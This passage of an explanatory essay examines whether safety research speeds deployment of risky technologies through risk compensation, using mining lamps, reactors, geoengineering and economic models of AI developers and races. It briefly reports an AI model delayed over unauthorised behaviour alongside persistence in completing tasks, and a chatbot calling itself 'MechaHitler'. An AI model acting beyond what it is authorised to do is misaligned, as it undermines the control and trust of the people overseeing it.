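# Whether safety research lowers the barriers to deploying risky technologies

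## What safety research is and how it could speed deployment

Safety research is work that aims to reduce the chance or severity of harm from a technology, or to estimate how large that harm might be. Engineers do it when they design emergency cooling for a nuclear reactor, and AI companies do it when they test a new model for dangerous behaviour before release. This work often prevents harm, but it may also lead to the technology being used more. Danger frightens customers and gives regulators a reason to refuse a licence, so research that removes some of the danger also removes some of the restraint on use.

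Coal mining is an early example. Miners needed flames to see by, but a naked flame could ignite firedamp, the explosive methane that seeps out of coal. In 1815 the chemist Humphry Davy and the colliery engineer George Stephenson separately devised lamps that kept the flame from igniting the gas outside. *Nature and Utility of the Davy Safety Lamp* (1842), a set of instructions to colliers from the Royal Commission on Children in the Mines, describes firedamp as having been until then "an almost insurmountable obstacle" to working many pits. *Safety Underground* (2015), by the historian of science Frank James, recounts how the lamps let owners mine deeper, gassier seams and raise output. Deaths per million tons of coal in the north-east of England had climbed steeply up to 1815 and fell just as steeply afterwards. Yet a parliamentary committee reported in 1835 that the Davy lamp had led to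 more accidents, partly because owners had reopened workings they had once closed as too dangerous. These findings are compatible, because the number of accidents can rise while deaths per ton fall if output grows fast enough.

Economists call the behaviour behind this risk compensation, which means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay that uses AI as its running example, distinguishes three degrees. Compensation is partial if it cancels some of the safety gain, full if it cancels all of it, and more than full if people end up in greater danger than before. People can compensate without misjudging the risk. A mine owner who understood the lamp might have sent men into a worse seam because the coal was now worth the remaining risk.

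### Nuclear power, solar geoengineering and human-feedback training

A nuclear reactor splits uranium atoms to produce heat, which makes steam to drive a generator. The fuel keeps giving off heat after the reactor shuts down, so it always needs cooling. If the cooling fails for long enough, the fuel overheats and melts, an accident called a core melt, and radioactive material may escape.

Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), the most studied form of solar geoengineering, would cool the Earth by releasing reflective particles high in the atmosphere. Legal Planet's *Arguments over Solar Geoengineering Research* describes solar geoengineering as reflecting around 0.5% to 1% of incoming sunlight. The particles stay up for months while greenhouse gases last for centuries or longer, so whoever started would have to keep releasing particles. Nobody has yet tried SAI at a scale that would cool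 the planet.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training language models, AI systems that produce text. People compare a model's answers and pick the better ones, a second model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. OpenAI used the method to build its chatbot ChatGPT.

### Four routes to more use

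Safety research speeds deployment (putting a technology into real use, as distinct from studying or testing it) most directly when it solves a problem that was blocking it. A law, a company rule or public opposition may prevent deployment until that problem is solved. The researcher Wei Dai makes this argument about AI in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it, and argues that they are unlikely to deploy a system while such a problem looks unsolved. Problems that are obscure or commonly overlooked don't delay deployment. Solving the legible problems therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the others. Dai concludes that, for someone trying to prevent an existential catastrophe, work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value, and that making obscure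 problems legible is worth more than working directly on either kind.

Several readers of the post doubted its premise. One of them observed that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". If leaders release systems whatever the open problems, then solving those problems does not bring deployment forward, and the argument fails. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio makes a similar point in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), where he complains that safety efforts inside the companies are not slowing the race enough. Dai also reports a different objection from Paul Christiano, one of the developers of RLHF, that researchers may have to work through a legible problem before they can reach an obscure one. That seems right for some problems, though it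 leaves open how much time the extra work uses up. The doubt about the premise is more serious, because solving a problem can speed deployment only as much as the problem was holding it back, and barriers to deployment differ a great deal between a licensed reactor and a piece of software.

Safety research can also speed deployment by providing a substitute for an existing protection. By 1852 another parliamentary committee had concluded that better ventilation was the best defence against firedamp, and that mine owners had neglected it because they trusted the safety lamp. Reactor designers later offered engineered safeguards as a substitute for distance from cities. Such a substitution puts more people at risk if the new safeguard fails, even if the number of mines or reactors stays the same.

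Safety research may also speed deployment by making the product better. A chatbot that ignores instructions and insults its users is both hazardous and hard to sell, and the same training may fix both problems. *Notes on risk compensation* distinguishes two possible effects of RLHF. By making models more reliable, RLHF may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable systems than they otherwise would have. It may also have helped them build more advanced capabilities. Only the first effect is risk compensation. The second would increase use even if the developer had never worried about safety, so a surge in use after a safety improvement could come from developers becoming less cautious, from a better product, or from both.

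Finally, research can make people more confident than the facts justify. Men carried the Davy lamp into gas believing that it protected them, but it became unsafe if a single wire of its gauze broke or rusted through, and fairly gentle air currents could defeat it. Similarly, analysts who add up the ways a reactor might fail can count only the failures they have thought of, so a low total may reassure people more than it should. One reader of *Notes on risk compensation* suggested countering such false assurance by putting effort into showing how little risk a safety project had really removed.

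### Two routes to less harm

But the same research also reduces harm in two ways. The familiar one is that it makes each use of the technology less dangerous. For example, the gauze in a miner's safety lamp holds back the flame, which prevents explosions in seams the owners would have mined anyway.

The other is discovery, where research reveals an unknown danger, or shows that a known one is worse than people supposed, and so deters use. In September 2026 OpenAI delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because of security concerns that its own researchers had raised. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), the company's head of safety systems said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and that OpenAI had to weigh its greater persistence in completing tasks against unauthorised behaviour. This is one decision, made at a time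 of heavy political pressure and explained by the company itself, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that AI developers never hold anything back.

*Notes on risk compensation* uses "safety work" to mean only making the technology itself safer, and recommends tests of dangerous capabilities as an alternative that risk compensation does not undermine. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice. A commenter on the essay argued that much technical safety research already works like testing, since it helps people reach a shared view of how high the risks are. Testing can also lower the barrier to deployment if it finds that a danger is smaller than the public feared.

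### The break-even point

A little arithmetic shows when the gain survives. Call the amount of use exposure, counted in whatever unit suits the technology, such as reactor-years or flights. Then

expected harm = exposure × probability of an accident per use × damage per accident.

Suppose research cuts the probability by a fraction r, so that 1 − r of it remains. Total expected harm still falls unless exposure times damage grows by more than a factor of

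1 / (1 − r).

Small safety gains are much easier to lose than large ones. If the risk per use falls by 20%, the break-even factor is 1.25, so a 25% increase in use cancels the gain. Use would have to double to cancel a 50% cut and grow tenfold to cancel a 90% cut. Harm also depends on how much damage each accident does, and a technology can spread into places where an accident hurts more people. In 1835 an explosion at Wallsend killed 102 men and boys in a seam that, according to the mining engineer John Buddle, miners could work only with the Davy lamp.

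French coal mines at the end of the nineteenth century came close to break-even. In 1885 they employed nearly 100,000 people, of whom 169 died in accidents. By the turn of the century there were two-thirds more miners and about the same number of deaths. Risk per miner had therefore fallen by 40%, for which the break-even factor is 1.67, and the workforce had grown by that factor. This doesn't show that safety drew in the extra miners, since industry wanted the coal anyway. The formula compares totals and doesn't identify causes, so the claim that safety research speeds deployment always needs separate evidence that use would have grown less without it.

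The value of r must be the fall in accidents per use that occurs in practice, after people have changed their habits. If engineers promise a 50% cut but users grow careless and the real cut is only 20%, use can grow by only a quarter, rather than double, before total harm exceeds its original level. False assurance does harm because people expand their use according to the improvement they believe in, while accidents depend on the real one. If everyone believes a safeguard cuts accidents per use by 90% but it really cuts them by 50%, a fivefold increase in use would look prudent but would multiply total harm by two and a half.

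When danger has kept use of a technology at or near zero, almost any growth in use exceeds the formula's break-even factor, so total accidents rise. *Notes on risk compensation* gives the example of aeroplanes. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now.

### Benefits and irreversible losses

Hardly anyone would prefer that world, because people value being able to fly. Nearly every useful invention would look harmful if we counted its accidents and ignored its benefits. Greater use may even reduce harm overall if it displaces something worse. For example, a nuclear reactor that replaces a coal-fired power station brings some risk of a core melt but removes a steady output of smoke and carbon dioxide. We therefore can't conclude much from a rise in accidents after a safety improvement until we know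 what people gained and what they would have used instead.

That reasoning works best for small, frequent accidents. When there are thousands of them, the average is a good guide to what will happen. Insurers can price the risk, victims can receive compensation, and people can learn from each accident how to make the next less likely. If use of the technology has grown too far, people can cut it back. None of this is possible with a single irreversible catastrophe. A 1% chance of killing ten million people has the same expected harm as 100,000 deaths spread over decades of ordinary accidents, but only the ordinary accidents leave time to change course. A bad enough catastrophe also ends the benefits that were supposed to justify the risk.

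The change from no use to some use matters most. If a system has a 10% chance of causing an irreversible disaster, no sane developer would switch it on. Suppose research lowers that chance to 2%, and a developer now finds the gamble worthwhile. The system is five times safer, but the risk to the world has risen from zero to 2%. If the developer would have switched it on anyway, the same research would have cut the risk from 10% to 2%. Whether the research raises or lowers risk therefore depends on what the developer would have done without it, which is usually the hardest thing to find out.

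### A separate worry about geoengineering

Critics of research on SAI often fear that the prospect of cooling the planet artificially will weaken efforts to cut emissions. This differs from the worry that research makes deployment more likely, because the harm would come from the extra carbon dioxide and could occur even if nobody ever deployed SAI. Legal Planet describes the supposed path from research to deployment as a slippery slope, in which studying SAI as one normal option among others builds momentum towards using it, regardless of the evidence.

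Legal Planet argues that blocking research can't guarantee that no one will use SAI. A government facing severe climate damage might deploy it anyway, knowing less about its effects, and if the block did prevent all use, people would have to bear whatever climate change SAI could have averted. The break-even formula still applies, but because there may be only one decision to count, exposure becomes the probability that anyone deploys SAI. If research would halve the expected harm from a deployment, it lowers total expected harm as long as it less than doubles that probability. Someone who thinks deployment is more likely than not even without research should then welcome the research, since a probability above one half can't double, while someone who thinks deployment is very unlikely without it has reason to hesitate. Legal Planet doesn't estimate the probability of deployment with or without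 research, and it concedes that nobody can conclusively refute a fear about how politicians might behave. Surveys can test the claim about emissions by asking whether people who learn about SAI become less willing to support cuts, but they provide little evidence about whether any government would use SAI.

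## A model of one developer choosing how much risk to take

The break-even formula takes the growth in use as given. To predict that growth, we need a model of how a developer decides how much risk to take. *Notes on risk compensation* (May 2024), by the economist Philip Trammell, offers a simple one. It has one developer, who has no rivals, knows the risks exactly and weighs them rationally. Even this developer may respond to safety research by taking so much more risk that a catastrophe becomes more likely.

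### The developer's problem

People outside the company first do some amount of safety work, S. The developer then chooses C, which stands for how capable the system is, how widely to deploy it, or both. Once deployed, the system either causes a catastrophe immediately or is safe. The probability that it is safe, or the probability of survival, is

P = exp(−C/S),

where exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Survival is certain when C is zero. Capability lowers it, safety work raises it, and only the ratio between them matters.

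The developer's payoff is zero after a catastrophe and C + k otherwise. The constant k is how much better the developer finds life without the technology than life after the catastrophe. Adding C directly is only a choice of units, since one unit of C is defined as whatever increase in capability is worth one unit of payoff to the developer. One commenter pointed out that many useful AI systems couldn't cause an existential catastrophe. Trammell replied that C = 0 can stand for the most capable system that is completely safe, so k already includes the value of those harmless systems.

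The developer maximises the expected payoff,

(C + k) × exp(−C/S).

A small increase in C raises the payoff on survival by a proportion 1/(C + k) per unit, and lowers the probability of survival by a proportion 1/S per unit. The developer keeps going while the gain exceeds the loss and stops when they are equal, at C + k = S. The best choice is therefore

C = S − k if S is greater than k, and C = 0 otherwise.

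Putting this back into the survival formula gives, for S greater than k,

P = exp(−(1 − k/S)).

With k = 1, the developer deploys nothing dangerous at S = 1, and survival is certain. At S = 2 the developer chooses C = 1, and survival falls to 0.61. It falls to 0.47 at S = 4 and 0.41 at S = 10, and approaches 0.37 as S grows without limit. The developer triples C as S rises from 2 to 4. If C had stayed at 1, survival would have risen to 0.78.

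The developer is not making a mistake, because its expected payoff rises from 1 at S = 1 to 1.2, 1.9 and 4.1 at the later values of S. The larger prize more than makes up for the worse odds.

The result depends on the sign of k. If k = 0, the developer sets C equal to S, so doubling the safety work doubles capability. The chance of survival stays at 0.37 regardless of the amount of safety work, so compensation is full. For a danger smaller than extinction, a start-up might be close to this position if it would go bankrupt either without its product or after a disaster caused by the product.

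When k is negative, the developer considers life without the technology worse than the catastrophe. In this case safety work does raise survival. With k = −1, survival rises from 0.14 at S = 1 to 0.22 at S = 2 and 0.33 at S = 10. Such a developer takes enormous risks even when safety is poor, so it increases C less than proportionally as safety improves. Trammell regards positive k as more typical, which seems right for nearly any technology that could kill large numbers of people.

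### Safety work as a price cut

Because survival depends only on C/S, doubling S lets the developer have twice as much capability at the same risk. The developer then gives up half as much survival for each unit of capability, which is similar to the ordinary economic effect of halving a good's price.

Trammell compares the developer to a shopper who buys carrots and potatoes, with carrots standing for capability and potatoes for survival. If a government pays for better carrot farming, carrots get cheaper and the shopper will probably buy more of them. Whether the shopper also buys more potatoes depends on what the food is for, so a government that wanted people to eat more potatoes wouldn't normally start by subsidising carrots. A shopper who wants a stew with a fixed ratio of carrots to potatoes will spend part of the saving on potatoes, but one who only wants calories may switch to carrots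 altogether.

At k = 0 the developer is exactly between these shoppers and chooses the same chance of survival as before. A positive k makes survival and capability closer substitutes, since surviving is worth something even with no capability. With k = 1, the value of surviving without capability is half of what the developer stands to lose at S = 2. At S = 10 it is only a tenth, and the developer takes risks almost as freely as one with k = 0.

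### When the developer and society disagree

A developer may become better off by its own standards while leaving everyone else worse off. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call this the dangerous valley problem. They define alignment as how far an AI system acts as its developer intended. Work on alignment can make a system safe enough for the developer to want to deploy it, but not safe enough for deployment to benefit society. They attribute this difference to externalities, meaning harms to people other than the decision-maker.

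Trammell cites their discussion, and his model can reproduce the valley if the developer's k stays at 1 while the rest of society has k = 5, because it has more to lose, and values capability just as much. At S = 1 the developer deploys nothing, and society's expected payoff is 5. At S = 2 the developer deploys, and society's payoff drops to 3.6. It is still only 3.8 at S = 4 and doesn't get back to 5 until S = 8. By then the probability of survival is down to 0.42, but the technology is valuable enough to make up for it. If only survival counts, society never gets out of the valley.

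Guest and colleagues propose governance as the remedy, such as licences that let regulators block deployments riskier than society will accept, and strong security to stop reckless groups from stealing models. They still think alignment work should be a priority, and expect such measures to make public support for alignment work highly beneficial.

### A limit on useful capability

So far the developer could always gain more by going further. In practice the gains eventually stop, if only because greater capability costs more to build and run. Suppose that C can't exceed 3, and keep k at 1.

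| Safety work S | C without a limit | Survival without a limit | C with a limit of 3 | Survival with a limit of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 3 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 29 | 0.38 | 3 | 0.90 |

With the limit, the probability of survival falls until S = 4, where the developer reaches the limit. After that, all further safety work goes into raising survival, but the probability doesn't reach 0.99 until S is about 300, and it never returns to 1, its value at S = 1.

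Trammell expects the U-shape to be typical and extends the aeroplane example. Once planes were safe enough for many people to fly, further safety work made each flight much less likely to crash. Flying as recklessly as possible would give passengers little more than a slightly cheaper ticket and a few minutes saved on the safety video, so airlines had little to gain by giving up the extra safety. The example isn't quite a U, because it counts all crashes on the way down and crashes per flight on the way up. But it shows why compensation weakens once people have most of what they want from a technology.

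Heroin illustrates the other end. Trammell suggests that people use it much less than alcohol, even though it is apparently more enjoyable, mainly because it is so dangerous. If heroin were as safe as alcohol, it would probably become more popular than alcohol and kill more people than alcohol does now, and therefore far more than heroin does now. Law and stigma also limit heroin use, but the thought experiment shows how much danger can suppress demand.

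A hard limit exaggerates how suddenly compensation stops. As capability approaches its most useful level, a little more adds almost nothing, so a developer would give up the last bit for even a small gain in safety. After further safety work, the developer would want to take some of it back. Trammell therefore expects at least slight compensation even for very safe technologies. Making planes 1% safer, on this view, would increase flying or carelessness slightly, by much less than 1%.

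Gan's (2026) model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* includes a limit of this kind. It fixes the endpoint, an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and lets AI labs choose only how fast to approach it. In one version, a common rule sets the same pace for all the labs, so they behave much like a single developer. When safety research becomes 25% more productive, the share of computing power that the rule gives to capability research rises from 0.06% to 0.22%, but the probability of catastrophe falls from 5.8% to 4.9%. Doubling the original productivity of safety research raises the share to 1.96% and lowers the risk to 3.5%. The faster pace offsets only part of the safety gain, as we would expect when going faster can't make the final prize any bigger. Gan chose the inputs to illustrate a scenario rather than estimating them from data, so the direction of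 the result deserves more weight than the percentages.

### Other ways for risk to grow

Trammell chose the exponential survival curve for simplicity. The price-cut argument works for any curve on which a given improvement in safety lets the developer multiply capability by some fixed factor, whatever the starting point, without changing the risk. In the comments, Trammell tries P = 1 − C²/S, where the first steps in capability carry almost no risk. With k = 0, the developer chooses C = √(S/3) and survival is always 2/3, so compensation is again full. With k = 1, survival falls from 0.89 at S = 1 to 0.80 at S = 5 and 0.75 at S = 16. Safety work still lowers survival, but less sharply than under the exponential curve, and there is no longer a threshold below which the developer deploys nothing.

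Trammell also wrongly lists P = S/(C + S) as a curve to which all the results apply. Once S exceeds k, the expected payoff on this curve keeps rising with C, so without a limit there is no best choice and the developer keeps raising C until survival is close to zero. With k = 1 and a limit of 3, the developer jumps from C = 0 to C = 3 as S passes 1. Survival drops from 1 to 0.25, then climbs to 0.57 at S = 4 and 0.77 at S = 10. All the harm comes from the decision to deploy, and any safety work after that helps. Two developers with the same values and the same limit could therefore respond to the same research in opposite ways, depending on a curve that nobody has measured for AI.

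### Mistaken beliefs and delays

Real developers don't know the survival curve. One commenter doubted that people who work on AI capabilities want very different things from people who work on safety, and thought they mostly disagree about the size of the risk. Trammell thought their preferences probably do differ, for example in how much they care about the distant future, but accepted that differences in belief could well matter more.

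Overconfidence makes the outcome worse but doesn't necessarily change whether safety work helps or hurts. Suppose a developer believes that outsiders have done twice as much safety work as they have, and so chooses C = 2S − k. With k = 1, survival is 0.37 at S = 1 and 0.22 at S = 2. These figures are far below those for a well-informed developer, but survival falls as S rises for both developers.

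The effect changes if the developer misjudges how much each additional piece of safety work achieves. Suppose the developer acts as if the amount of safety work were S² when it is really S. With k = 1 again, survival falls from 1 at S = 1 to 0.22 at S = 2 and 0.02 at S = 4. If the developer instead acts as if the amount were only √S, it raises C slowly, and survival falls to a minimum of 0.78 at S = 4 and then recovers, even with no limit on capability. Safety research is therefore most likely to backfire when developers overestimate how much protection it adds.

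If the developer commits to a level of C before outsiders do their safety work, it does not compensate by taking more risk, and the work raises the probability of survival. Trammell thinks reality lies between this and the main model, because developers do respond, but only after a delay. In the example with k = 1, moving from S = 2 to S = 4 gives a survival probability of 0.78 for as long as the developer stays at C = 1. If the technology causes frequent small accidents, later compensation does not undo the lives saved during that period. If the danger is a single catastrophe that would come with the next, more capable system, the delay mostly postpones the danger.

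Delays also make compensation hard to notice, so a researcher who sees no change in deployment a month after publishing a safety paper has learned very little about the paper's long-run effect. Trammell nevertheless expects compensation to be partial in most cases, because attempts to make things safer have usually helped somewhat when their effects have been measured. On this account, compensation should be more than full when life without the technology is clearly better than the catastrophe and the developer gets far less from the technology than it would if safety were no concern.

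The model also leaves out the developer's own safety work. A developer might do less of it because outsiders have done more, which economists call crowding out. That would cancel some of the benefit of the outsiders' work even if the developer never raised C.

### If nobody is holding back

The most important objection in the comments is to the second condition, which a commenter called "meaningful restraint", meaning that people hold back a lot from what they could achieve if they weren't worried about safety. The commenter didn't think this was happening in AI and thought it might never happen. As in the replies to Wei Dai's argument, safety work can't speed up developers who will go as far as they can regardless, so nothing offsets its benefits. In the model, this is the right-hand side of the U, where C is already at its limit.

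Trammell largely agreed about the present, and added to the essay that it wasn't obvious whether compensation matters much for AI. But Trammell thought there was a good chance this would change. AI systems in 2024 were neither very capable nor very dangerous, so fear wasn't holding developers far below their limit. If later systems offer something close to utopia along with a large risk of disaster, developers will have much more to gain from going further and a stronger reason to hesitate. OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 suggests there is now some hesitation, though one delayed release shows much less restraint than the model requires.

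The reply implies that safety research done before that point can later do harm, because its results persist when the limit rises. With k = 1 and a limit of 3, raising S from 4 to 10 lifts survival from 0.47 to 0.74. If technical progress then raises the limit to 20, a developer with S = 10 moves up to C = 9, and survival falls to 0.41. With S = 4, the developer would have stayed at C = 3, and survival would have stayed at 0.47. The objection therefore supports safety research only while developers remain unrestrained, or if the systems it makes safer are the ones that matter most.

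### Choosing safety work that is harder to offset

Trammell's advice is for people who want to maximise the probability of survival, holding other considerations equal. Its most useful part is to favour work that makes moderately capable systems safer without doing as much for the most capable ones. Suppose a developer values no deployment at 1, a medium system at 2 and an advanced system at 4, and the probability of survival is 0.8 with the medium system and 0.35 with the advanced one. The expected payoffs of the two systems are 1.6 and 1.4, so the developer deploys the medium system. Research that raises the medium system's survival probability to 0.9 leaves that choice unchanged, so overall survival rises to 0.9. Research that instead raises the advanced system's survival probability to 0.5 lifts its expected payoff to 2, so the developer switches to it and overall survival falls from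 0.8 to 0.5.

There are good reasons to work on advanced systems anyway. Trammell notes that if many people are already making the medium systems safer, another researcher's contribution there may just crowd out someone else's. Safety research on the advanced system would also be a clear gain if the developer were going to deploy that system regardless.

Trammell also recommends working in areas where developers will be slow to turn a safety improvement into more capability, and doing work that reduces risk by more than developers believe it does. The second kind of work is hard to do on purpose. Keeping a safety technique secret would keep developers from compensating by taking more risk, but they usually can't use a technique they don't know about.

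The value of k also matters, although it would be hard to estimate. A safety technique that mainly makes capability easier to gain backfires more on developers with a higher k, who are more content without the technology. Raising S from 4 to 10 cuts survival from 0.61 to 0.45 with k = 2, compared with 0.47 to 0.41 with k = 1. Trammell suggests that life without AI may be better in the United States than in China because the United States is richer, in which case such work on American systems would lead to more compensation. Work that mainly makes survival easier to secure is better aimed at developers with a higher k, because they shift more strongly towards safety.

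Trammell suggests pairing safety work with a legal cap on capability where compensation looks likely to be large. With k = 1 and C capped at 1, survival is 0.61 at S = 2, 0.78 at S = 4 and 0.90 at S = 10, so the cap makes safety research raise survival instead of lowering it as in the original example.

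## Models of competing developers

Competition gives a developer another reason to take risks, because a firm or state that holds back may lose the prize to a less careful rival.

### Why a shared breakthrough can change nothing

Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe built the safety-performance tradeoff model to study this pressure. In the model, each firm chooses one combination of safety and performance from those it knows how to build. A higher-performing system is more likely to win the contest and more likely to cause a disaster. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces an interactive version of the model, begins with a scenario in which researchers discover a cheap way to make many AI systems act as intended and tell every company about it, yet some years later the deployed systems are as risky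 as ever. Each firm could have kept its performance the same and become safer, but it used the discovery to raise performance to avoid falling behind.

A small example shows how this can happen. Two firms choose performance levels p₁ and p₂, and the first firm wins with probability

p₁ / (p₁ + p₂),

a rule that Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, use in a related model. A firm with twice its rival's performance therefore wins two times out of three. Suppose that only the winner's system can cause a disaster, and that it is safe with probability exp(−p/S), where S is again the amount of safety work. Without a disaster, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. A disaster costs each firm d.

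When the firms are level, a little more performance raises a firm's chance of winning by 1/(4p) per unit. It also lowers the chance of a safe outcome by a proportion 1/S, which matters to the firm in the half of cases where it wins, and then costs it both the prize and d. The gain equals the loss when

1/(4p) = (1 + d)/(2S), so that p = S/(2(1 + d)).

With d = 1, each firm sets its performance, p, at a quarter of S, and the chance of a safe outcome is exp(−1/4), or about 0.78, regardless of the amount of safety work. If S doubles, both firms double their performance, so neither gains an advantage and the risk doesn't change. All of this risk comes from rivalry, since a firm with no competitor would win with even the weakest system and would have no reason to build a more dangerous one.

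### The performance boundary

As with a single developer, compensation stops at the limit of useful capability, which Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary. We can cap p at 1 in the example and compare firms that count the damage from a disaster (d = 1) with firms that care only about losing the prize (d = 0).

| Safety work S | Performance, d = 1 | Chance of safe outcome, d = 1 | Performance, d = 0 | Chance of safe outcome, d = 0 |
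|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 |

Doubling safety work from 2 to 4 doesn't reduce the risk from the more careful firms, which still have room to raise performance. It cuts the risk from the careless firms, which are already at the performance limit, from 39% to 22%. Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety improvements may be most useful when companies are not safety-conscious, and that with somewhat careful companies only the largest improvements are sure to help. The performance limit may also move. If a safety technique helps researchers find new ways to raise performance, even the careless firms will use them and offset some of the safety gain.

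Modeling Cooperation says that a breakthrough could leave total risk higher than before, but only if the improvement applies at every level of performance and a particular kind of rule decides the winner. It considers this combination highly unlikely in practice. One such rule compares firms by the difference between their performance levels instead of the ratio. If the first firm wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(p₂ − p₁)), and d and the limit both stay at 1, both firms choose zero performance when S is below 4 and go straight to the boundary when S is above 4. The chance of disaster therefore rises from zero at S = 3 to 18% at S = 5.

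Danger can restrain the firms more under the difference rule than under the ratio rule. Under the ratio rule, a firm whose rival has almost no performance can win almost for certain by adding a tiny amount, so someone always takes some risk. Under the difference rule, a tiny amount of performance gives only a tiny advantage, so enough danger keeps both firms at zero. The developer in *Notes on risk compensation* also starts from zero, which is why safety work can do so much damage there. The likelihood of a rise in total risk therefore depends largely on how much firms would hold back without the breakthrough.

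Modeling Cooperation lists three kinds of safety work that can reduce risk even away from the boundary. The first, which Trammell also recommends, is work that doesn't carry over to higher performance. The second is work that only the leading firm receives. The leader can keep part of the benefit as safety because its rival hasn't become faster. The third is work that helps the laggard when the leader is already at the boundary and can't respond by speeding up.

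Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes a bigger difference to who wins. In the two-firm example, if the chances of winning depend on the squares of the performance levels, the chance of a safe outcome falls from 0.78 to 0.61. They also find that when each side's capabilities are published, rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, while rivals who learn that they are close cut safety drastically. On balance, publication makes the race safer unless a small lead makes a very large difference to who wins, which counts in favour of publishing the results of capability tests in most races.

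### When a laggard cuts corners

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two rival states that want to be first to use a dangerous technology, such as an AI weapon. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, with a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. It can wait or deploy a version at or below the limit of its knowledge. A version at the limit is the most likely both to win and to cause a disaster. At level 3 the technology is perfectly safe and always works, so waiting is worthwhile if the rival isn't about to win. A disaster gives both states a payoff of −1, winning gives 0, and losing gives −e, where e is a number between 0 and 1 that they call enmity.

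In one example from Stafford and colleagues, enmity is 0.3, one state is at level 2 and the other is at level 1. Deploying one step below the limit carries a 5% risk of disaster. If deploying at the limit carries a risk above about 20%, both states wait, and if the laggard catches up, both deploy the safer version. Their parameters then imply a 3.7% chance that the race ends in disaster. If research lowers the risk at the limit to 18%, both states would deploy at the limit once the laggard caught up. The leader expects this and deploys its safer version at once, which raises the overall chance of disaster to 9.4%. If the risk at the limit falls to 16%, both states deploy at the limit from the start, and the overall chance is 17%.

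Research that lowers the risk of the most powerful version from 22% to 16% therefore more than quadruples the overall chance of disaster. Further improvement reduces that chance, because the states have no riskier version to move to. But even when the most powerful version's risk is down to 6%, the overall chance of disaster is 6.4%, still above its original level. These figures assume that the states settle on the least dangerous pattern of behaviour that neither wants to depart from, so real rivals could do worse.

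Greater enmity between rivals never makes the race safer, but it makes safety research more likely to help. Like firms at the performance boundary, bitter rivals will use the most dangerous version anyway. Where rivals still hold back, Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might delay sharing small improvements until they add up to a large one, or might work on the safety of less powerful versions so that states use those instead.

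Whether the laggard gambles depends on enmity and on how well its inferior technology works. It waits if losing would be tolerable or if it has almost no chance of winning, but deploys at its limit if losing would be terrible and its technology might just succeed. If it caught up, it could get the same performance from a version it understood better, so a close race can be safer than one with a capable and desperate laggard. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some behavioural support. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development under three levels of maximum risk, and falling behind drove unsafe choices. However, the risk in the experiment fell on the player who took it, whereas a disaster hurts both sides in the main version of Stafford and colleagues' model.

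In a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, which Gan summarises, two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing a risk of disaster. They can keep racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Safety research could therefore enable a race by reducing the risk that had prevented it.

### Cheaper computing and the safety tax

Jensen and colleagues ask what happens when computing power gets cheaper. Each firm splits its computing between performance and safety, according to

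p = B × Xₚ^β and s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ).

Here Xₛ and Xₚ are the amounts of computing devoted to safety and performance, and s is the odds against the firm causing a disaster, so s = 4 means an 80% chance that it doesn't. The parameters A and B measure how productive the computing is, while α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve as firms use more of it. The safety tax, θ, is how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance rises.

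If a firm multiplies both kinds of computing by c, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). For example, if α = β = 0.5 and the firm buys four times as much computing, the odds improve by a factor of 1.4 when θ = 0.5 and halve when θ = 2. Jensen and colleagues find that for identical firms, cheaper computing makes disaster less likely if θ is below α/β and more likely if it is above. This pattern held when they solved the model for many combinations of values, but they have not proved it in general. Safety research that brought θ below the threshold would make every later fall in the price of computing reduce the risk of disaster instead of raising it.

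They also find that a third party could make disaster as unlikely as it wished by subsidising one firm heavily enough. The favoured firm would be so far ahead that it could devote its cheap computing to safety. This assumes the prize for winning is fixed, since a firm that kept gaining from higher performance might not slow down. A small subsidy to a firm that is only somewhat more worried about safety than its rival often lowers overall safety, because the rival cuts corners to keep up and the favoured firm can't make up the difference.

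### When one company builds on another's model

Many companies adapt AI models built by other companies, and each side may leave safety to the other. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a legal minimum for safety can encourage this. In the simplest version of its model, a developer brings a general-purpose system to safety level g, and a specialist then raises it to a final level f. Safer products earn more revenue, which the two share, and each pays for its own safety work. If they split the revenue equally, then in suitable units the developer's profit is f − g² and the specialist's is f − (f − g)².

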